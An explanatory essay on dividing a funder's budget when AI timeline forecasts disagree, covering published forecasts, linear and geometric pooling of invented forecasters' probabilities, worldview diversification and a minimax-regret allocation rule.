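# Dividing resources when AI forecasts disagree: diversification, hedging and betting on one estimate

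## The disagreement and the decisions that cannot wait for it to end

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation markedly, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Published timelines differ by decades. In November 2026 one group of forecasters expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. A few months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had given 2050 as the date for AI that outperforms most professionals. Meanwhile, charitable funders, governments, companies and individuals have to commit money and years of work whose value depends on who is right. Dividing those resources while the dispute lasts is a problem of decision-making under uncertainty, which better forecasting alone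 will not solve.

Suppose a charitable foundation must decide on two grant applications this year. One would train doctoral students in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and the first graduates would start work in about five years. The other would improve security and emergency planning at existing institutions and finish in eighteen months. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the doctoral programme will come too late to matter. If it arrives in 2050, the programme may have helped start a research field by then, but the emergency plans will have gone out of date long before.

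### What forecasters currently expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward. The figure for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers checked. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, released its fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.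 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. Several of these sources use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

| Source | What has to exist | Date of the answers | Central date |
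|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them alone than the best human team without AI | November 2026 | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | A system that meets the site's own criteria for AGI | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
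| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines that could take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

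The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Halstead thought the project's own model was too confident, and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent rather than the model's 70.

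The November revision was larger. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. All the forecasters in the group now think that the "Superhuman AI Researcher" in the table's first row will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

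A funder should treat that result as tentative. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Outsiders cannot check one of the most important points, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since August, Lifland's group has also assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down has to add time.

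The panel's 2050 date is also conditional, which makes it look earlier than the panel's overall view. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 median assumes that they will. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80 per cent gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent some time after 2050. The multiplication is rough because each figure is a median over many people. The standard for AGI is also high. The system must be on sale, must beat the strong professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

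Some evidence suggests that the panel expects AI to progress too slowly. Its members also predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR recorded 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is one benchmark over a few weeks, and it is only indirect evidence about a forecast for every desk job in the economy.

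AI Impacts' figures were already old when they were published, because the researchers had answered in December 2024. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its invitees. The surveys are most useful for showing how forecasts have shifted over time. The median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

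### Why the dates lie so far apart

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions, as the two AI Impacts rows show best. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to take over every occupation too. Yet the date for occupations is 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) had also found a gap in the 2023 round, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The survey's researchers cannot fully explain the gap but suspect that wording and definitions play a part. A funder's planning horizon would shift by decades depending on which of the two dates they used.

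Other forecasts differ because they concern different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects work, security or politics. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster, since companies can deliver software over existing networks. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

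One person can hold both views. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 per cent chance that it will then take less than ten more years for AI to actually do half of them. He could honestly give a date in the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on which milestone he meant. In an October 2026 survey of researchers, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It had only 103 respondents, so the percentages deserve little weight, but they show how little agreement there is about what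 AGI means.

People also quote different parts of similar distributions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses the example of Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2050. Someone worried about catastrophe will mention 2028, because a one-in-four chance of so large an event is alarming, while someone more conservative will point out that it probably won't happen that soon, and the two may not disagree about the forecast at all. For this reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points from a distribution instead of one. Its example is a 20 per cent chance that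 AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

Much disagreement remains after accounting for differences in definitions and reporting habits. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) broke down the variation in their panel's forecasts across all questions. About half came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that holds for timelines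 too, a funder who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of dates.

### Why waiting is also a choice

Ord argues that planners should adopt a broad distribution over dates. He thinks that holding the money until forecasters agree will fail, because the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events arrive, and by then only hasty and blunt measures will be left. Sarma and colleagues also warn that decisions may be due while the uncertainty remains, and point out that defence planners prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

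A year of new evidence does not reliably narrow the range either. One of the forecasters wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the data from 2026 should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but could easily increase it. If progress disappoints, the probability moves to later years and spreads out over more of them. The forecasts have also moved in different directions. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's dates for the automation of remote work shifted later, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a prominent advocate of long timelines, shifted earlier. Kokotajlo's dates then shifted back toward the present.

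The case for waiting is that forecasts carry information, sometimes a lot of it. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A funder who had locked its whole budget into a fifty-year plan in 2020 would have had reason to regret it. But the same change shows the risk of delay. The expected time left for preparation fell from about fifty years to about seven over those six years, so a funder who had done nothing could no longer buy most of what takes a decade to build.

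Holding money back favours some arrival dates for transformative AI over others, much as a grant does. A funder who postpones a decision is in effect betting on a late date, without anyone having argued for one. For example, a five-year programme that starts in 2027 is ready in 2032. If the funder waits until 2030 to start it, the programme is ready in 2035, and whatever it might have achieved is lost if transformative AI arrives between 2032 and 2035.

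### Four responses and an invented funder

A decision-maker who accepts that the dispute will continue has four broad responses, which can be combined.

- Bet on the best estimate: give the whole budget to the work with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.
- Split the budget, so that some of it goes to a hedge, meaning resources committed to limit the loss if one's main expectation proves wrong (worldview diversification extends the idea from rival dates to rival sets of beliefs).
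- Choose what works everywhere: pay for measures that are worth their cost whether transformative AI comes soon or late.
- Keep resources back on purpose, for the option value, which is what one gains by being able to choose later with more knowledge.

An invented example makes it possible to compare these responses in numbers. A funder has $100 million to spend on preparing for transformative AI. Its staff group possible futures into three scenarios. In Early, transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029. In Middle, it arrives from 2030 to 2039. In Late, it arrives in 2040 or after, or never arrives. Late includes "never" so that the three probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The funder consults three credible forecasters.

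| Invented forecaster | Early (by end 2029) | Middle (2030 to 2039) | Late (2040 or after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The numbers are made up, but real forecasters hold similar views. A resembles Kokotajlo's median of 2030 from earlier in the year. B reaches even odds in the late 2030s, close to Ord's median of 2038. C gives a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2039, somewhat more than the roughly 20 per cent implied by the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts for their own definition of AGI.

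A thinks the Early scenario is ten times as likely as C does. If the hypothetical funder picks one forecaster and backs the scenario that forecaster thinks most likely, it will spend the $100 million on work that must be finished by 2029 if it picks A, or on work that need not produce results before 2040 if it picks C.

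## Turning rival forecasts into planning weights

The hypothetical funder must decide how to use its three sets of probabilities before it can compare grants. It could merge them into one distribution. It could keep them separate and treat A, B and C as rival worldviews, which are sets of debatable beliefs about facts, values or method that favour a certain kind of spending. Or it could use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best alternative.

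Declining to use probabilities throws information away. A, B and C disagree about the Early scenario, but their probabilities for it all lie between 5 and 50 per cent, and a rule without probabilities treats a 5 per cent chance the same as a 50 per cent one. A change of wording can shift a survey's median by 56 years, which is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but a funder who thinks the forecasters know something should at least try merging their estimates first.

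### Why lasting disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Toby Ord makes the main argument for merging rival forecasts in his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He thinks the correct response to lasting disagreement among experts is to hold a broad distribution over timelines, rather than pick "short" or "long" as people usually do. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that the well-informed people who disagree see the matter more clearly, but among equals, the other person will see it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

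Ord also points out that many of the experts have broad distributions. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, yet its 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. (An 80 per cent interval leaves a 10 per cent chance on each side.) In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from 2023, every 80 per cent interval spanned at least 50 years. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

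Published forecasts differ partly because forecasters answer different questions, so the funder should ask every forecaster about the same event before combining their forecasts. A, B and C all answered the same question, but real forecasters rarely do.

### The trouble with planning for the likeliest date

A planner may accept the broad distribution but prepare only for its most likely part. Ord illustrates the problem by dividing Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms. The chance of arrival is 28 per cent during the current term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later still. Someone who prepares only for the next term, from January 2029 to January 2033, has a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. In 28 per cent of cases the preparations come too late, and in 37 per cent they may be out of date by the time they are needed. These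 shares are already old, since the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier in its April update, but the same problem arises with any distribution this wide.

The most likely period also depends on where the planner draws the boundaries. Kokotajlo's most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current term, but his most likely term is the next one. The invented funder's scenarios have the same weakness, because Late has no end date and gets a lot of probability simply from its length. If the staff split Late into decades, Middle might well become the most likely scenario even if no forecaster changed their mind.

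Ord expects some government ministers to make a different mistake and, on hearing that the experts are uncertain, choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also think it credible that it won't.

### Averaging the three forecasts

The simplest way to merge the forecasts is to take the ordinary average for each scenario, which statisticians call the linear pool. With equal weights on the three invented forecasters, Early gets (50 + 20 + 5) / 3 = 25 per cent, Middle gets (30 + 35 + 25) / 3 = 30 per cent, and Late gets (20 + 45 + 70) / 3 = 45 per cent. If the 30 per cent for Middle is spread evenly over its ten years, the pooled median falls in 2038. Ord's median is also 2038, but the pool puts more probability on the near term,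 since Ord gives only about a 10 per cent chance to the first three years.

The main alternative is the geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool. For each scenario, the funder multiplies the three probabilities together and takes the cube root, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. For Early, 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 is 0.005, and its cube root is about 0.171. The same steps give 0.297 for Middle and 0.398 for Late. Dividing each by their total, 0.866, gives roughly 20, 34 and 46 per cent.

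The two methods differ most when someone gives a very low probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has an example in which one expert gives an outcome a probability of 0.1 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent. The ordinary average is about 25 per cent and the geometric pool is about 3 per cent. If C cut the chance of Early from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent and moved the difference to Late, the funder's average for Early would fall only from 25 to 23 per cent, but its geometric pool would fall from 20 to 6 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as a strength of the geometric method, because experts who assign low probabilities have more influence on the result. But a single forecaster who answers "zero" can also reduce a scenario's pooled probability to zero, whatever the others forecast.

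Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has seen different evidence, geometric pooling amounts to averaging that evidence, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends it when the decision-maker can be certain that some of the experts have distinct data. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of a coin that may be biased. One person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging their distributions over the coin's bias produces two peaks, one on each side of the middle, although the combined 200 tosses point clearly to a fair coin. The geometric pool has one peak, in the middle, but it is too wide, as if the two people had seen only 100 tosses between them. Pettigrew and Weisberg call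 the method's overall record "a mixed bag".

Suppose instead that the forecasters have seen much the same evidence but interpret it with incompatible models. A might think that AI research will soon speed itself up, while C thinks that bottlenecks will prevent this. If one of them is right and the funder cannot tell which, the ordinary average of their forecasts is the correct calculation, and its two humps accurately represent what the funder knows. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging when someone has two expert opinions and no idea which to trust.

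The ordinary average also has a practical advantage, which is that a grant's expected value under the pooled forecast equals the average of its expected values under the separate forecasts. A hypothetical grant that achieves 100 units of good in Early and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 50 units under A's forecast, 20 under B's and 5 under C's. These average 25, which is also the expected value under the pooled probability of 25 per cent. The geometric pool would give 20. Disagreement about timelines seems to come more from rival models than from separate data, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same data often reach very different conclusions. The ordinary average is therefore the better default for the funder, and it gives planning weights of 25, 30 and 45 per cent.

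### Should every forecaster count equally?

An obvious way to try to improve on equal weights is to give more weight to forecasters who have been right before. The best evidence on this comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts. That is some reason to trust specialists over generalists on AI progress. But participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on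 risks over the rest of the century. This evidence is indirect because those views concerned catastrophes, not arrival dates, but it suggests that good scores on two-year questions are a weak guide to whose forecast for 2045 a funder should believe. The tournament does support pooling forecasts, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

Even the passing of time shifts the weights slowly. Suppose the funder starts with equal trust in A, B and C, and 2029 ends without transformative AI. A had given that outcome a 50 per cent chance, B 80 per cent and C 95 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to total 100 per cent. This leaves A with 22 per cent, B with 36 and C with 42. A has lost a third of its weight, but the funder would still be unwise to ignore it. By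 then, the funder can no longer prepare for Early.

A second adjustment concerns forecasters who share evidence. If a fourth invented forecaster, D, reads A's report, finds it convincing and publishes the same numbers, the equally weighted average for Early rises from 25 to 31 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Pettigrew and Weisberg show how quickly such errors can build up when two people repeatedly exchange opinions and each time treat the other's opinion as wholly new evidence. The two people end up counting the same observations many times. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, four coin tosses with one head come to look like six tosses with two.

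This is a real concern because people who forecast AI read one another constantly. *Deference on AI timelines* asked 91 users of two online forums in October 2022 whose views on timelines they relied on most. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written an influential forecast. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra with two other people who ranked high, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. The respondents were volunteers and the survey is four years old, but a funder who consulted twenty of them could easily have ended up with only four or five independent opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests asking people how they arrived at their dates as well as what the dates are. The funder can then give A and D one share between them.

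### The objection that averaging dilutes the best evidence

Ord's argument assumes that the people who disagree are roughly equals, and many forecasters would reject this. Staff at AI companies see models before release, and some outsiders have studied the question for years, while most survey respondents gave it a few minutes. If A knows much more than B and C, averaging their forecasts discards most of what A knows. The November forecasts strengthen this objection, since they changed sharply because of METR's access to information from inside Anthropic.

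However, better access does not always lead to agreement. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 per cent, after comments from several well-known forecasters. The AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research even sooner than it does, because many other researchers have longer timelines. Company staff may also be optimistic for commercial reasons, or because they work among people who share their view.

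The funder can answer the objection by giving A more, but not all, of the weight. The table shows how this affects the invented example.

| How the funder combines the invented forecasts | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Ordinary average, A counted twice | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| Ordinary average, 60% of the weight on A | 35% | 30% | 35% |

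Counting A twice has the same effect as letting D copy A. The extra weight is justified if A has better evidence, but not if A merely has more followers, so the funder needs to know which is true. If B and C share the remaining weight equally, as in the last row, Early becomes the most likely scenario only when A gets more than 60 per cent of the total, which means trusting A more than B and C combined. Some funders may have good reason to do that, but they should be able to explain what A knows that the others don't.

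### What a date leaves out

Forecasters who disagree about dates often disagree about much else, including the speed of takeoff, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's April update had a shorter timeline than Lifland's for the Automated Coder but a longer one for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. A funder who asked about only one of these milestones would conclude that this reader expects faster or slower progress than Lifland, depending on which one they chose.

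The date also affects who will be in charge and what will help. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects in his Forethought essay that the president, companies and technology will be much the same as today, and that a company will probably have recklessly set AI to improving itself. By 2035, other companies may lead, perhaps because an investment bubble has burst. American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have made the public far more willing to regulate. A grant that depends on good relations with today's leading companies could be excellent if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and worthless if it arrives in 2035.

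Averaging the dates alone can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose the invented funder considers a security grant that only matters in Early. According to A, there will be a sudden takeoff inside one company, and the grant would do a lot of good. According to C, even an early arrival would be gradual, with time to fix security later.

| Invented forecaster | Chance of Early | Benefit if Early happens | Expected benefit |
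|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 units | 5.0 units |
| B | 20% | 6 units | 1.2 units |
| C | 5% | 2 units | 0.1 units |

The average of the last column is 2.1 units. If the funder instead multiplies the pooled 25 per cent by the average benefit of 6 units, it gets 1.5 and undervalues the grant by more than a quarter. This happens because the shortcut ignores the fact that the forecaster who thinks Early most likely also thinks the grant would help most. It is safer to work out each grant's value under A's, B's and C's full set of beliefs, then average the results. The weights of 25, 30 and 45 per cent are good enough on their own when the forecasters broadly agree about what would help in each scenario.

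Averaging at the end still needs a common unit. If success under worldview A is measured by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and success under worldview C by how fairly societies share the gains from AI, the funder has no obvious way to add 5 units of one to 0.1 units of the other. It then has to keep the worldviews separate and decide how much money to give each.

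## Whether to back the best estimate or divide the budget

The hypothetical funder now has planning weights of 25 per cent for Early, 30 per cent for Middle and 45 per cent for Late. It could spend the whole $100 million on the work with the highest expected value, or divide the money among all the scenarios it takes seriously. Philanthropists have argued about this choice for at least a decade. They mostly had in mind disagreements about values, such as how much animals matter compared with people, and only some of their arguments apply to disagreements about forecast dates.

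### The case for betting everything on one option

If returns are constant, the hundredth million dollars does as much good as the first. In this version of the invented example, $1 million spent on a scenario achieves 10 units of good if that scenario happens and nothing if it doesn't. The expected value of $1 million is then 2.5 units for Early, 3 for Middle and 4.5 for Late. Late is the best use of the first million and, because returns are constant, of every other million too.

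| Invented funder's plan | Expected good | Chance of achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 million on Late | 450 units | 55% |
| Shares that match the weights (25, 30 and 45 per cent) | 355 units | 0% |
| Equal thirds | 333 units | 0% |

Dividing the budget in proportion to the probabilities lowers the funder's expected result by 95 units, about a fifth of the most it could expect to achieve.

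*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defends dividing the money, but first explains why a philanthropist can accept a gamble most investors would refuse, such as one with a 55 per cent chance of losing everything. (Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.) Investors diversify partly because going bankrupt is especially bad for them. A philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no such penalty, so a good enough chance of doing a lot of good makes up for the risk of doing none. This attitude, called risk neutrality, means judging gambles by their expected value alone. A risk-neutral funder can still care enormously about catastrophe, because it already counts the harm when it estimates the good of preventing one.

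There is also a moral argument for risk neutrality. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two treatments for two patients. The first has a 60 per cent chance of curing both and otherwise cures neither. The second is certain to cure one of them, chosen by coin toss. A donor who dislikes the thought of failing completely will choose the second, gaining peace of mind but lowering each patient's chance of a cure from 60 per cent to 50.

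The case for betting is even stronger when the options differ hugely in value. Karnofsky compared campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens with the best charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, by Open Philanthropy's estimate, while the charity saved a year of human life for about $100. To someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They still do 100 times as much good if people are valued 100 times as highly as hens, but they are worthless if hens have no moral weight. The right weight for hens is unlikely to fall in the narrow range that makes the two options about equally good. With ratios like these, a funder could think a worldview has only a 1 per cent chance of being right and still expect to do the most good by spending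 the whole budget in line with it.

### Karnofsky's case for dividing

Karnofsky nonetheless defended worldview diversification, which he defined as putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible. His case depended mainly on two conditions.

Karnofsky gave strong uncertainty as one reason to divide the budget among worldviews. He thought that Open Philanthropy might abandon its favourite worldview just by reasoning better about the information it already had, since some intelligent people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. He found this uncertainty hard to model, but tended to think that the plausible worldviews were all "in the same ballpark of expected value".

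The other condition was diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on the same thing achieves less than the one before. In fields such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities. He guessed that spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. This was his intuition in 2016, and AI safety can presumably absorb much more money today.

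Karnofsky's example has ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units under the best worldview and 1 unit under any other, and that returns diminish so much that spending the whole budget on the best worldview achieves only twice as much as spending a tenth on it. Backing only the best worldview then achieves 10 units, while an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The even split would achieve less if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky acknowledged that a worldview whose opportunities are orders of magnitude better probably outweighs the problem of diminishing returns.

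In his second argument, he treats worldviews as people with different values instead of as competing guesses. He imagines them negotiating behind a "veil of ignorance", before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more money will put some of it into the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person loses about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while someone who turns out poor gains far more than that.

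Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for dividing the budget. Staff who know several fields allow a grantmaker to expand quickly in whichever field later looks best. A grantmaker with experience in many causes is also useful to more donors, and so reaches a wider audience. He did not think any of this applied to an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

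### How Coefficient Giving states the practice now

Karnofsky (2018) later proposed a more formal version of the method in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. The grantmaker would divide its money into "buckets" for different worldviews. It would size each bucket based on how much credence it gave the worldview, how much was at stake if the worldview was right, and "fairness agreements" among the worldviews.

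Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews. They prioritise measurable gains in health and wellbeing (often for the world's poorest people), preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. The organisation says it has no precise formula for balancing them, and that smaller donors, or those with strong convictions, may sensibly focus on one area.

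The main justification for diversifying has changed since 2016. Karnofsky started from expected value, but doubted how far it made sense to compare worldviews that way. Coefficient Giving now finds moral philosophy the most compelling reason. It thinks worldviews are often incommensurable, with no shared scale for comparing the good done under each. It therefore tends to divide money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that the result will not be the best by any single standard. It acknowledges that this position is controversial in philosophy. Diminishing returns are now a second argument, for readers who think a common scale exists.

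None of the four worldviews is about when AI will arrive. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both hold the worldview about catastrophes. A grantmaker could therefore divide its budget across all four and still bet all its AI funding on a single date.

### Which arguments apply to forecasts

The argument from diminishing returns applies fully whether people disagree about facts or morals, because the best projects for an early arrival run out just as the best animal charities do. The argument that enormous differences in value justify betting on one option is weaker for arrival dates than for hen welfare. The invented forecasters' probabilities for Early differ by a factor of ten at most, and the pooled probabilities of the three scenarios differ by less than a factor of two. A funder would need another reason to think one option was hundreds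 of times better, such as a much greater chance of affecting the outcome in one scenario.

The veil of ignorance argument mostly doesn't apply to disagreements about forecasts. Suppose A and C both want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree only about when it might happen. If they negotiated without knowing which forecast they would later hold, neither would have any reason to demand a share of the money for their own date. Both would want it spent wherever the combined evidence suggested it would do the most to prevent the catastrophe. If the funder prepares for Early and Early happens, C still gets the outcome C wanted, even though C's forecast was wrong. By contrast, someone who cares about hens gets nothing they value when the money goes to a cause they consider worthless.

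The argument from incommensurability fails for the same reason. No experiment can establish how much a hen's suffering matters, but by the end of 2029 funders will know whether A's Early scenario came true, apart from some disagreement over definitions. A funder can give such an event a probability and compare the good done in different scenarios on one scale.

If the forecasters also disagree about what counts as success, the funder can set a separate budget for each set of values and use the pooled forecast within each budget. Giving each forecaster a budget as well would treat a disagreement about dates as a disagreement about values.

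Karnofsky's practical arguments still apply, with one exception. He thought that a grantmaker with ten very different causes could reasonably hope for at least one success, and that having none would be some evidence of a mistake. Work on different dates does not provide this kind of evidence, because only one of the three scenarios will happen. A funder that splits its money equally among them already knows that two thirds will go to scenarios that never happen, so it would be unfair to judge the staff by how much of the budget turned out to be useful.

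### Why a Bayesian concentrates and a minimax planner splits

The dispute becomes clearer with only two kinds of work, Early and Late, and constant returns. Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes to Early work, which leaves 1 − *s* for Late work. The whole budget would achieve *v* units of good if spent on Early work and *w* units if spent on Late work. A divided budget therefore achieves

*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × *w*.

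The funder does not know *v* or *w*. A Bayesian funder assigns probabilities to their possible values and puts the average of each into the formula. The result changes at a constant rate as *s* rises, so it is always highest at one end of the range. The whole budget should go to Early if *v* has the higher average, and to Late if *w* does. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* makes the general point that maximising a linear objective always gives an all-or-nothing answer. Justifying a split requires a further assumption, such as diminishing returns, risk aversion or a different decision rule.

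Minimax regret is one such rule. To apply it, the planner needs only limits on how good each kind of work could be. Suppose *v* could be anything from 0 to *V*, and *w* anything from 0 to *W*. If Early work turns out to be better, the funder regrets the money it gave to Late, and its regret is

*v* − [*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × *w*] = (1 − *s*) × (*v* − *w*).

This is largest when Early work is as good as it could be and Late work is useless, which gives (1 − *s*) × *V*. If Late work turns out to be better, the same reasoning gives a largest regret of *s* × *W*. Moving money to Early reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the worst case is mildest where the two are equal. Setting (1 − *s*) × *V* equal to *s* × *W* gives

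*s* = *V* / (*V* + *W*).

The planner splits the money equally only if the two limits are equal. Suppose the invented funder's $100 million could achieve at most 1,200 units if spent entirely on Early work and at most 400 if spent entirely on Late work. The formula gives Early 1,200 / 1,600 of the money, or $75 million. The largest regret is then 300 units whichever kind of work proves better, compared with 400 if everything goes to Early and 1,200 if everything goes to Late.

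This is a valid reason to split the budget, but a weak one for a funder that has forecasts, because the formula doesn't use them. The limits are also largely guesswork. If the staff decided that Late work could achieve 1,200 units, the formula would move $25 million from Early to Late, even if they thought that result almost impossible.

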